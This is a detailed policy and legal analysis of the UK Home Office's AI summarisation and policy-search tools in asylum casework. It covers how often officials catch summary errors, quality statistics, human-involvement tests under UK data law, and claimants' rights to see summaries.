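Suppose ACS generated 1,400 faulty summaries in that time. If officials noticed half of them but were too busy to report more than 1% of those, the inbox would get seven reports. It would also get seven if they noticed only 1% and reported half of those. A manager couldn't tell from the number of reports whether officials were noticing half of the faulty summaries or missing nearly all of them.

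An inbox is still useful because a single report can reveal a new kind of fault, such as a summary that merges two claimants' stories, and developers can then search for others like it. But the inbox mostly collects errors that are easy to see. An official can report an invented detention because it appears in the summary, but she won't report an omitted beating if she doesn't know it is missing.

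Even errors that staff notice can go unreported if the reporting route is poorly designed. Before the Home Office added a reporting form to Helios, its border watchlist, it told staff not to include personal information when they reported a mistake. The ICO found that this made it virtually impossible to provide the information needed to correct someone's record. The department also acknowledged that staff may not have reported errors because they didn't know how. After it added the form, it received thousands of reports. A button beside each ACS summary that sends the summary and transcript to a specialist would probably bring in many more reports than an inbox.

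### What the routine quality checks can find

Norris told Parliament that the department also regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions, and that assessors ask whether the official considered all the documents submitted to support the claim. These checks could catch errors caused by a bad summary, such as a refusal letter that ignores the beating. Illingworth reports that the checks do not cover the summary itself, and that Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed this.

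This check does little for most claimants, because the routine sample covers only 2% of decisions. It is also weak when APS leaves something out before the interview, because the file then contains no sign that the official ignored anything. A good assessor might still notice a question that the official should have asked.

The checkers may also be unreliable. Tuckett describes a second layer of assurance in which senior caseworkers review the work of technical specialists. In the year to October 2025, only 38% of those reviews of decision work had a satisfactory result, and some units weren't doing the reviews at all. Specialists with the same job title screened the pilot summaries, so the 9% they removed could be an underestimate. However, checking a summary against a transcript is a narrower task than assessing a whole asylum decision, and the specialists may well be better at it.

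### Where the 23 minutes come from

Ministers claim both that ACS saves 23 minutes per transcript and that officials still read all the evidence. Illingworth objects that the time saved is time officials would have spent reading the transcript, so ACS saves time only "to the extent that the summary replaces the record".

He is right about what the pilot measured. The 23 minutes came from comparing how long the two groups took to review transcripts. Skipping 16 pages of a 50-page transcript would save about a third of the time, close to what officials with ACS saved. The interviews with users offer some further support. A few said they saved little time because the summaries gave no references to the transcript. They were presumably trying to check the summaries, so officials who didn't check them may have saved the most time.

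But officials could also save time without skipping anything. Reading a 12,000-word transcript once at 240 words a minute takes 50 minutes. Officials with ACS took about 49 minutes on average, so they could have read every word if transcripts were around that length. The comparison group may have spent its extra 23 minutes rereading earlier pages to work out how the story fitted together. Users described the summary as a refresher that oriented them to the claim, which fits this explanation just as well.

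Norris replied for the Home Office in April that officials must read all the evidence. This requirement doesn't settle the matter, because officials don't always follow the department's rules on AI. Tuckett found improper use of Copilot and ChatGPT, and 38 of the 252 officials in his office's July 2025 survey also said they had used AI tools other than ACS and APS for interviews or decisions. Some of those tools may have been permitted, but probably not all of them were.

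A simple experiment could show how much officials skip. As soon as an official finished with a transcript, a researcher would ask her about a few important facts that the summary had left out. If officials with ACS remembered the beating as often as officials without it, Illingworth's objection would be much weaker. If they remembered it much less often, officials would in practice be relying on the summary instead of the record, whatever the rules require.

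### Decisions without the tools

A faulty tool could still be an improvement if officials make worse mistakes without it. Tuckett's report contains the best figures on the quality of their decisions before ACS was introduced nationally. Assessors score each decision from 1 to 5, and scores of 1 and 2 count as satisfactory. The department wants at least 75% of decisions to reach that standard.

| Period | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory, but right outcome | Unsatisfactory and wrong |
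|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

The first period ended before either pilot began, so it is the closest to a baseline without the tools. The last two periods include some use of APS but very little of ACS, which only six officials in the inspectorate's survey had used. In its own analysis, the Home Office put the final figure at 62% instead of 54%, and inspectors couldn't reconcile the two.

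Other checks had worse results. In August and September 2025, a central casework team reviewed 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 had too little evidence behind them and were therefore likely to be incorrect. This was one small exercise, but it shows that poor casework can help claimants as well as harm them.

These figures weaken any argument that compares ACS with a perfectly careful official. They can't show that ACS is better than real officials, because the 22% is a failure rate for summaries and the 46% is the share of decisions that were unsatisfactory. A fair comparison would need to include how often unaided officials miss a fact like the beating, and no published figure shows this.

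ACS could make officials less likely or more likely to miss decisive facts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official reading without ACS misses a decisive fact in 10% of transcripts, and that ACS also omits it in 10%. If she reads just as carefully with the summary and their misses are unrelated, both miss the fact in only 1% of cases. If she relies on the summary and only glances at the transcript, the fact is lost in up to 10% of cases, and the tool saves time without improving anything. If she also misreads what she glances at, the result is worse than without ACS.

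High staff turnover makes it less likely that officials will check ACS's output carefully. Tuckett found that annual attrition among decision-makers was 42% in the year to May 2025, and that people typically left after about 11 months. Many would therefore leave before learning what kinds of mistake ACS tends to make.

There is little sign so far that the tools have sped up the system as a whole. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group found that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. The tools may not have caused these changes. The queue had shrunk considerably, which leaves fewer cases to decide, and the remaining ones may be harder. A saving of 23 minutes was also unlikely to show up in these figures, because applicants wait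 weeks or months for a decision.

### The Home Office's other replies

When a member of Parliament asked about the tools' accuracy, Norris replied that the Cabinet Office Evaluation Taskforce, a central government team, had reviewed and agreed the methods used in the pilots. This is reassuring about how the department planned the pilots, but it doesn't make their results apply to unscreened summaries. The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout, monitoring them continuously in the early stages, and evaluating them fully after deployment.

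For APS, Norris cited continuing tests by subject experts and the team that writes the country notes. He gave no results, and the tests had stopped by August, so the department can no longer offer them as a safeguard. Norris told Parliament that the department can audit its logs of officials' questions, so it could easily restart the tests. An expert could pick 300 of those questions at random, compare the answers with the country notes and report how many answers left out something important.

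In the third reply, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the department regularly monitors the tools and has "already committed to publishing updated evaluations on their roll out". *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, a UA.News article that draws on a Guardian report, describes a similar commitment. Neither article says when the evaluations will appear.

A change in the quality statistics could make the new evaluation harder to interpret. In February 2026 Norris said that the department had delayed its annual figures on decision quality while it reviewed the method and thresholds for publishing them. Tuckett reports a plan to relabel decisions with the third and fourth quality scores, currently counted as unsatisfactory, as "correct decisions with errors". In the year to October 2025, 54% of decisions were satisfactory and 40% were unsatisfactory with the right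 outcome, so about 94% could count as correct under the new labels. Comparing decisions before and after the ACS rollout would require the original scores, because otherwise the relabelling would look like a large improvement.

### Outside scrutiny

Outsiders have had little success getting the records behind these claims. In June 2026, the ICO upheld the department's refusal to release information about the pilot evaluation, relying on freedom of information exemptions for the formulation of government policy and for information provided in confidence. The ICO ruled on disclosure, not on whether the evaluation was sound.

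In April, Mike Tapp, a junior Home Office minister, told Parliament that the department had not confirmed whether it would publish its data protection impact assessments for the tools. Open Rights Group and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, have sent their findings to the data regulator. According to Bot Mutiny, the regulator is investigating the Home Office's refusal to explain how staff use the tools and how they learned to use them.

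The tools are also missing from the government's public register of algorithms, which can be quite informative, as its GOV.UK Chat entry shows. Illingworth found only one Home Office entry, for a visitor visa system, although other public bodies, including the courts service and the schools inspectorate, have registered AI tools that summarise text. The Home Office replied that development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. Alsherif and Deen add that the department confirmed it had not followed the principles of the government's AI Playbook, which was published before either tool was rolled out nationally.

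The department has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". That describes ACS reasonably well, but not APS, which every decision-making unit had by July 2025. Early deployment is also when an audit could prevent the most harm.

The borders inspector is the most obvious candidate to examine the tools in use. Tuckett's 2026 report discussed them only in a short passage, which described APS's effectiveness and reliability as "varied", and his fieldwork ended before the national rollout of ACS. The inspectorate's list, *Current inspections* (2026), showed no live inspection covering the tools in July 2026, though one listed inspection concerned the Home Office's review of refusals before appeal.

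In October, WIRED reported that the inspectorate was considering an investigation and had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for the following year. The inspectorate replied that it couldn't confirm topics before publishing its priorities, so an inspection is possible but not certain. Inspectors could take a random set of live cases and compare each transcript with its summary and decision letter, which the published checks have not done. This would show how many errors reached a decision.

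Judges already catch some AI errors, but only those that they or the claimant can see. In a July case described by WIRED, a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. WIRED doesn't say whether ACS or APS was involved. A lawyer can check whether a cited document exists, but Yonas's lawyer can't check a summary for omissions because claimants don't see the summaries.

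Any inspection next year may examine different tools from the ones in use now. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company will retire GPT-4 in January. WIRED describes the asylum tools as built on GPT-4, but Open Rights Group identifies the model as GPT-4o. Microsoft may also keep its hosted version available for longer. If the Home Office has to change the model, it will need new checks to replace its results for the 203 summaries.

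## What the law requires of human review, testing and notice

The UK has no AI-specific statute, so no law sets a maximum error rate for ACS or a minimum detection rate for the officials who review its summaries. The test under data protection law is whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The test under public law, the rules on how public authorities must act, is whether that person considered everything that mattered and treated the claimant fairly. An official in Yonas's case could pass the first test by thinking hard about the summary and still fail the second if the summary leaves out the beating.

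### When a score counts as a decision

The best-known case on automated decisions is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. It is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

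Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

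If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the law would have had a gap. SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score, and the lender couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Under EU law, then, a decision may count as automated even if a human signs the final letter. If officials accepted nearly every recommendation from a tool like IPIC, a claimant could argue that the recommendation was the real decision. This reasoning is harder to apply to ACS, because its summaries don't rate claims and no kind of summary is known to lead to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap between two organisations, whereas the Home Office both generates the summary and decides the claim. The judgment came after the UK had left the EU, so UK courts can consider it but don't have to follow it.

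### Meaningful human involvement

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

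If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person about it, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion and sexual orientation, and many asylum claims depend on such data. A solely automated decision that uses it needs either the person's explicit consent or both a basis in law or contract and a substantial public interest.

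These four safeguards don't apply if an official was meaningfully involved, so the Home Office wouldn't owe them to Yonas if it showed that she was. This is reasonable if her involvement protects him at least as well as the safeguards would, but much less reasonable if she tends to miss omissions that he would notice.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful". With Parliament's approval, the Secretary of State can make regulations that specify which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to decide whether officials who see only a summary are meaningfully involved.

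For now, the best guidance comes from the data regulator, the ICO. The test in its *Meaningful human involvement* is whether a person can exercise real influence over a decision before it takes effect, and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it", so rubber-stamping isn't enough. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance on the new rules and will feed into a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published with the draft, mentions evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

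The table below shows how the test might apply to four ways of handling Yonas's claim. The middle column is a guess at how the regulator or a court would see each one.

| What the official does | Is she meaningfully involved? | Does she consider the beating? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole transcript carefully and decides | Yes | Yes |
| Reads the summary, skims the transcript and writes her own reasons | Probably | Perhaps not |
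| Reads only the summary, but weighs the claim and writes her own reasons | Arguably | No |
| Signs a refusal that a tool has drafted, without opening the file | No | No |

The second official has the authority to reach any outcome, knows asylum law and makes up her own mind. Because the test mostly concerns what she is able to do, it can count her as meaningfully involved even if she would catch only half of the omissions in a trial. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, comes closer to addressing how well she reviews. It names automation bias as a cause of review that isn't meaningful, and says reviewers should have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge the AI's output.

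The same Act requires much less human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as automated if an official could have intervened but never looked at it.

### Rules in the EU, the US and Canada

Other governments have written rules specifically for AI. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act treats tools that help authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk, although a tool that only does preparatory work may not count as high-risk. Developers must test high-risk tools against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Authorities must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training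 and authority. These duties do not apply yet, and they do not bind the Home Office.

In the US, the Office of Management and Budget issued rules in April 2025 for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. The rules call for testing before use, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency using a tool like ACS could argue that a summary is not a principal basis for the decision, much as the Home Office describes ACS as an aid.

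That argument would be weaker in Canada, whose Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers tools that assist an official's judgement as well as tools that replace it. Departments assess each system's likely impact, and a higher impact brings stricter requirements for outside review, staff training and human involvement.

All three regimes treat competent staff as a safeguard, but none of these requirements obliges a department to measure how many errors its staff catch. A department could test its tool, train its staff and assign them to oversee it without learning if they miss half of the tool's omissions.

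### The duty to consider everything material

The fullest analysis of the UK rules for ACS and APS is a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, which Open Rights Group published in March 2026. It is commissioned advice, not a court ruling, and the barristers had only public information about the tools. They finished it in February, before the national rollout of ACS.

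The barristers' main argument starts from the long-standing rule that an official deciding an asylum claim must take "everything material into account", as Lord Justice Sedley put it in the Court of Appeal case *Karanakaran*. That includes what the claimant said and what is known about his country. In their view, the official has to consider this material herself, even if an AI tool has already processed it.

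This rule suits omissions well. If the official relies on a summary that omits the beating in May, she hasn't considered a material fact, even if every sentence she read was true. A fabrication would more naturally lead to the complaint that the decision rests on a material mistake of fact, such as the belief that soldiers detained Yonas for two days. Such a mistake can make the decision unlawful if it makes it unfair.

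But the barristers accept that "no issue would arise" if the official properly considers all the source material and uses the summary only as an aid. The Home Office says this is what happens. In a reply to a freedom of information request, it described ACS as an additional aid that doesn't remove the need for the decision-maker to review the full transcript. So the disagreement is largely about what officials do in practice. Like Illingworth, the barristers suspect that the time savings depend on officials relying on the summaries.

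The barristers complained that they could find no clear guidance telling officials to consider all the source material. Norris has since told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence, which weakens the complaint, but a minister's statement isn't an instruction to caseworkers. The barristers also want software that makes officials open the source and records that they did, though the record wouldn't show whether they had read it.

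### The duty to make enquiries

Public authorities must also take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they act. Lawyers call this the *Tameside* duty, after a case from the 1970s. The barristers argue that it is especially demanding here because a wrong refusal could send someone back to persecution. In their view, the Home Office needed to do these things before adopting the tools:

- measure how often ACS and APS produce inaccurate output
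- assess whether the tools make asylum decisions worse
- assess the risk of bias and discrimination
- consider whether something other than these tools could save as much time

It should then keep monitoring all of this after the rollout.

The Home Office could partly answer this argument for ACS. Specialists screened every pilot summary, assessors compared the quality of decisions, and specialists have checked 203 live summaries since April. A court might decide that this was enough, since the duty is only to make reasonable enquiries. The argument looks stronger against APS, because its pilot measured users' confidence instead of the share of wrong answers, and the expert tests that followed had stopped by August.

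The barristers' list doesn't include the detection rate, although a serious assessment of decision quality would probably have to include it. They propose measuring quality by how far the tools correctly identified the material facts or lost them, which is a better measure than the one the Home Office used. A department using it would have to count omissions.

The barristers also raise Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman treatment and requires a rigorous assessment before the state removes someone who might face either. They think the state risks breaching Article 3 if it uses a tool that loses material facts and there aren't enough safeguards, such as a robust appeals process. They don't think that using AI automatically breaches it.

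### How binding the AI Playbook is

The government has also set instructions for its own departments in the AI Playbook, which the Government Digital Service published in February 2025 after consulting departments, including the Home Office. Among other requirements, departments "must" be clear about the objective measures they use to assess an AI system's output. They must have human checks to validate the output where the impact or risk is high, and they must reconsider whether to use AI at all if the risks are too high.

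Open Rights Group's barristers list at least 29 of these passages and introduce them all as mandatory. But some of the most relevant ones are worded more softly. Departments "should" fully test a product before deployment, and "should" regularly check the live tool and give users a way to report problems. Home Office lawyers would surely point out that "should" is weaker than "must".

The Playbook has limited legal force. Public authorities normally have to follow their own policies unless they have a good reason not to, but the barristers think it unlikely that this rule currently applies to the Playbook as a whole. They expect courts to use it as a guide to what is reasonable and fair. If the Home Office has ignored the Playbook, as its reported admission suggests, that would help a claimant's case but would not be enough on its own to win it.

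Its reach is uncertain. One passage tells departments to make users aware of an AI system so that they can contest it. An official is clearly a user of ACS. Yonas never interacts with it, so the department could argue that the passage doesn't cover him, although he has the most reason to contest what ACS produces.

### Data protection and equality duties

A summary of Yonas's interview is his personal data, and probably sensitive data because it covers his politics. Even if his claim doesn't count as an automated decision, ordinary data protection rules require the Home Office to keep the data accurate, process it transparently and explain what it is for. Yonas has the right to see the data and have mistakes corrected. Inventing a detention clearly breaks the accuracy rule. Leaving out a beating breaks it less clearly, but the right to correction also covers data that is incomplete for the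 purpose it is used for. A summary meant to help decide an asylum claim seems incomplete without the beating, which shows that the danger has grown.

The law's immigration exemption applies where these rights would be likely to harm effective immigration control. Open Rights Group's barristers can't foresee how showing a claimant a summary of his own words could cause such harm. These rights are less useful for APS, because its answers are mostly about countries rather than Yonas.

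The Equality Act also requires departments to have due regard to discrimination and equality. A department can breach this duty by failing to look for bias, even if there is none, because the duty concerns the process rather than the outcome. The Home Office found no sign that the tools affected some groups differently, but it acknowledged that the ACS pilot was too small to test every characteristic.

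In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that the department had completed equality and data protection assessments for both tools before the pilots. A week later, another minister, Mike Tapp, said the department intended to publish updated equality assessments once ACS was fully in use. The barristers say they can't be satisfied that the department has met its duty without seeing an assessment. Their complaint about secrecy is fair, though the unpublished assessments could still be good.

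The live checks are probably too few to show whether ACS's summaries fail more often for women than for men. If half of the 203 summaries were of women's interviews and half of men's, and about 22% failed overall, the margin of error on the difference in failure rates would be roughly 11 percentage points, so the checks could miss a noticeably higher rate for women.

### Showing the summary to the claimant

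Yonas has an advantage over every official who reviews the summary, because he knows what he said. An official has to search a long transcript for something she doesn't know is missing. If Yonas read the summary, or an interpreter read it to him, he would probably notice at once that it left out the beating.

For a claimant to get an error in the AI summary put right, someone has to tell him the summary exists, show it to him and let him correct it before the decision, and the official has to act on the correction. Each step depends on the one before, and at present the first doesn't happen. The Home Office says it won't inform claimants because the tool is only an aid and the official still has to review the transcript. The barristers argue that fairness gives claimants a right to know that AI is being used and how, and to see the summary. They consider the current failure to tell claimants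 likely to be unlawful.

Telling Yonas changes little if the official considers the whole transcript, but it could decide his case if she doesn't. The department's reason for not telling him depends on her considering all of it, and nobody has published evidence of how thoroughly officials read.

Having claimants check the summaries could greatly reduce the number of omissions that go unnoticed. As an invented example, suppose 360 of 10,000 summaries leave out something important and officials notice 48% of these, so about 187 pass. If claimants checked half of those 187 and noticed 80% of the omissions, they would catch about 75, leaving 112. A claimant would check the summary against his own memory, so he would be less likely than a second official to miss the same things as the first.

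The official could also handle his correction quickly. If he writes, "You left out what happened to my brother in May," she can search the transcript for the brother and read the passage in a minute or two. If there is no such passage, she knows he is adding something new and can ask him about it. She also has to treat the correction fairly, because a claimant who fixes a tool's mistake hasn't changed his story.

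This check has limits. Some claimants have no lawyer, or are too frightened or ill to read an account of what happened to them. Some won't know that a missing fact matters. Yonas might think the two opposition meetings are the most important part of his claim and not mention the beating. The department would also have to pay for translation and wait for replies, which would use up some of the time saved.

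Yonas could check an APS answer only with help, since he may know little about the law on deserters' relatives. A lawyer could compare the answer with the country notes, which are public. Seeing the answer before the interview would help most, because if it left out reprisals against relatives, the lawyer could make sure that Yonas talked about his brother.

Without notice, a claimant's main way to get the summary is to request his personal data, and his lawyer could ask specifically for any ACS summary. The Home Office generally has a month to reply, which may be too late, and few claimants would think to request a document they don't know exists.

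This also affects legal challenges. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, Open Rights Group believes its opinion will allow claimants who suspect that AI played a part in their case to bring challenges. But a claimant also has to connect the refusal to something the summary left out or invented, and needs the summary to do so.

### Appeals, and the tribunals' own use of AI

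If the Home Office refuses his claim, Yonas can usually appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. The appeal can correct a mistake even if he doesn't know about ACS. He has access to the interview transcript and recording, and he can tell the judge about the beating himself. The transcript proves that he mentioned it at the time, which protects him from the charge of inventing it later.

The appeal works less well if APS led the official to omit a question. If nobody asked about his family and he didn't mention them, the transcript contains nothing to support him. His account of the beating then first appears after the refusal, and a judge may wonder why he didn't give it earlier.

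Appeals are also slow and expensive. The backlog nearly doubled in a year, and the barristers cite a newspaper estimate of about £4,000 per appeal. Assuming an official's time costs £30 an hour, the 23 minutes saved on each transcript are worth £11.50, so one appeal caused by a faulty summary would cancel the savings on nearly 350 transcripts. Appeals also don't correct every error. Claimants rarely challenge a decision in their favour, so a wrongful grant based on an invented detention would probably stand.

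The tribunal may then use AI itself. Judges can use Copilot to summarise evidence, list the issues in dispute and put them into a template for the decision, according to Eastern Eye. Judges must give their decisions within two weeks of a hearing. The courts service said the tool is mainly for transcribing decisions that judges dictate and doesn't contribute to analysing or weighing evidence. But deciding which issues are in dispute is close to analysis. If the list leaves out the danger to Yonas's family, a judge working through the template might give that danger too little thought.

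The Home Office's tool and the tribunal's could also omit the same fact. Models often handle the middle of long documents badly, so both summaries could leave out a beating that Yonas described halfway through his interview. The tribunal's review would then be less independent of the original decision than it looks.

In an appeal, unlike in the Home Office's process, the parties can point out at a hearing whatever an AI summary missed. Yonas or his lawyer can tell the judge to look at page 31. For this reason, Open Rights Group's barristers accept in a footnote that AI summaries could be very useful to a busy judge. The safeguard depends on Yonas having a hearing and preferably a lawyer, and the government has proposed replacing the current system with an independent appeals body, whose procedures could differ.

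Judges can also use Copilot to compare a draft decision with the evidence and submissions and identify what the draft leaves out. This use is promising because a mistaken flag takes the judge only a few minutes to check, and if the tool correctly points out that the draft never mentions the beating, she can fix the decision before Yonas receives it. The danger is that when the tool flags nothing, she takes that as proof that nothing is missing. The Home Office could try the same check on its officials' decision letters, provided that the software compared each letter with the full transcript rather than the ACS summary.
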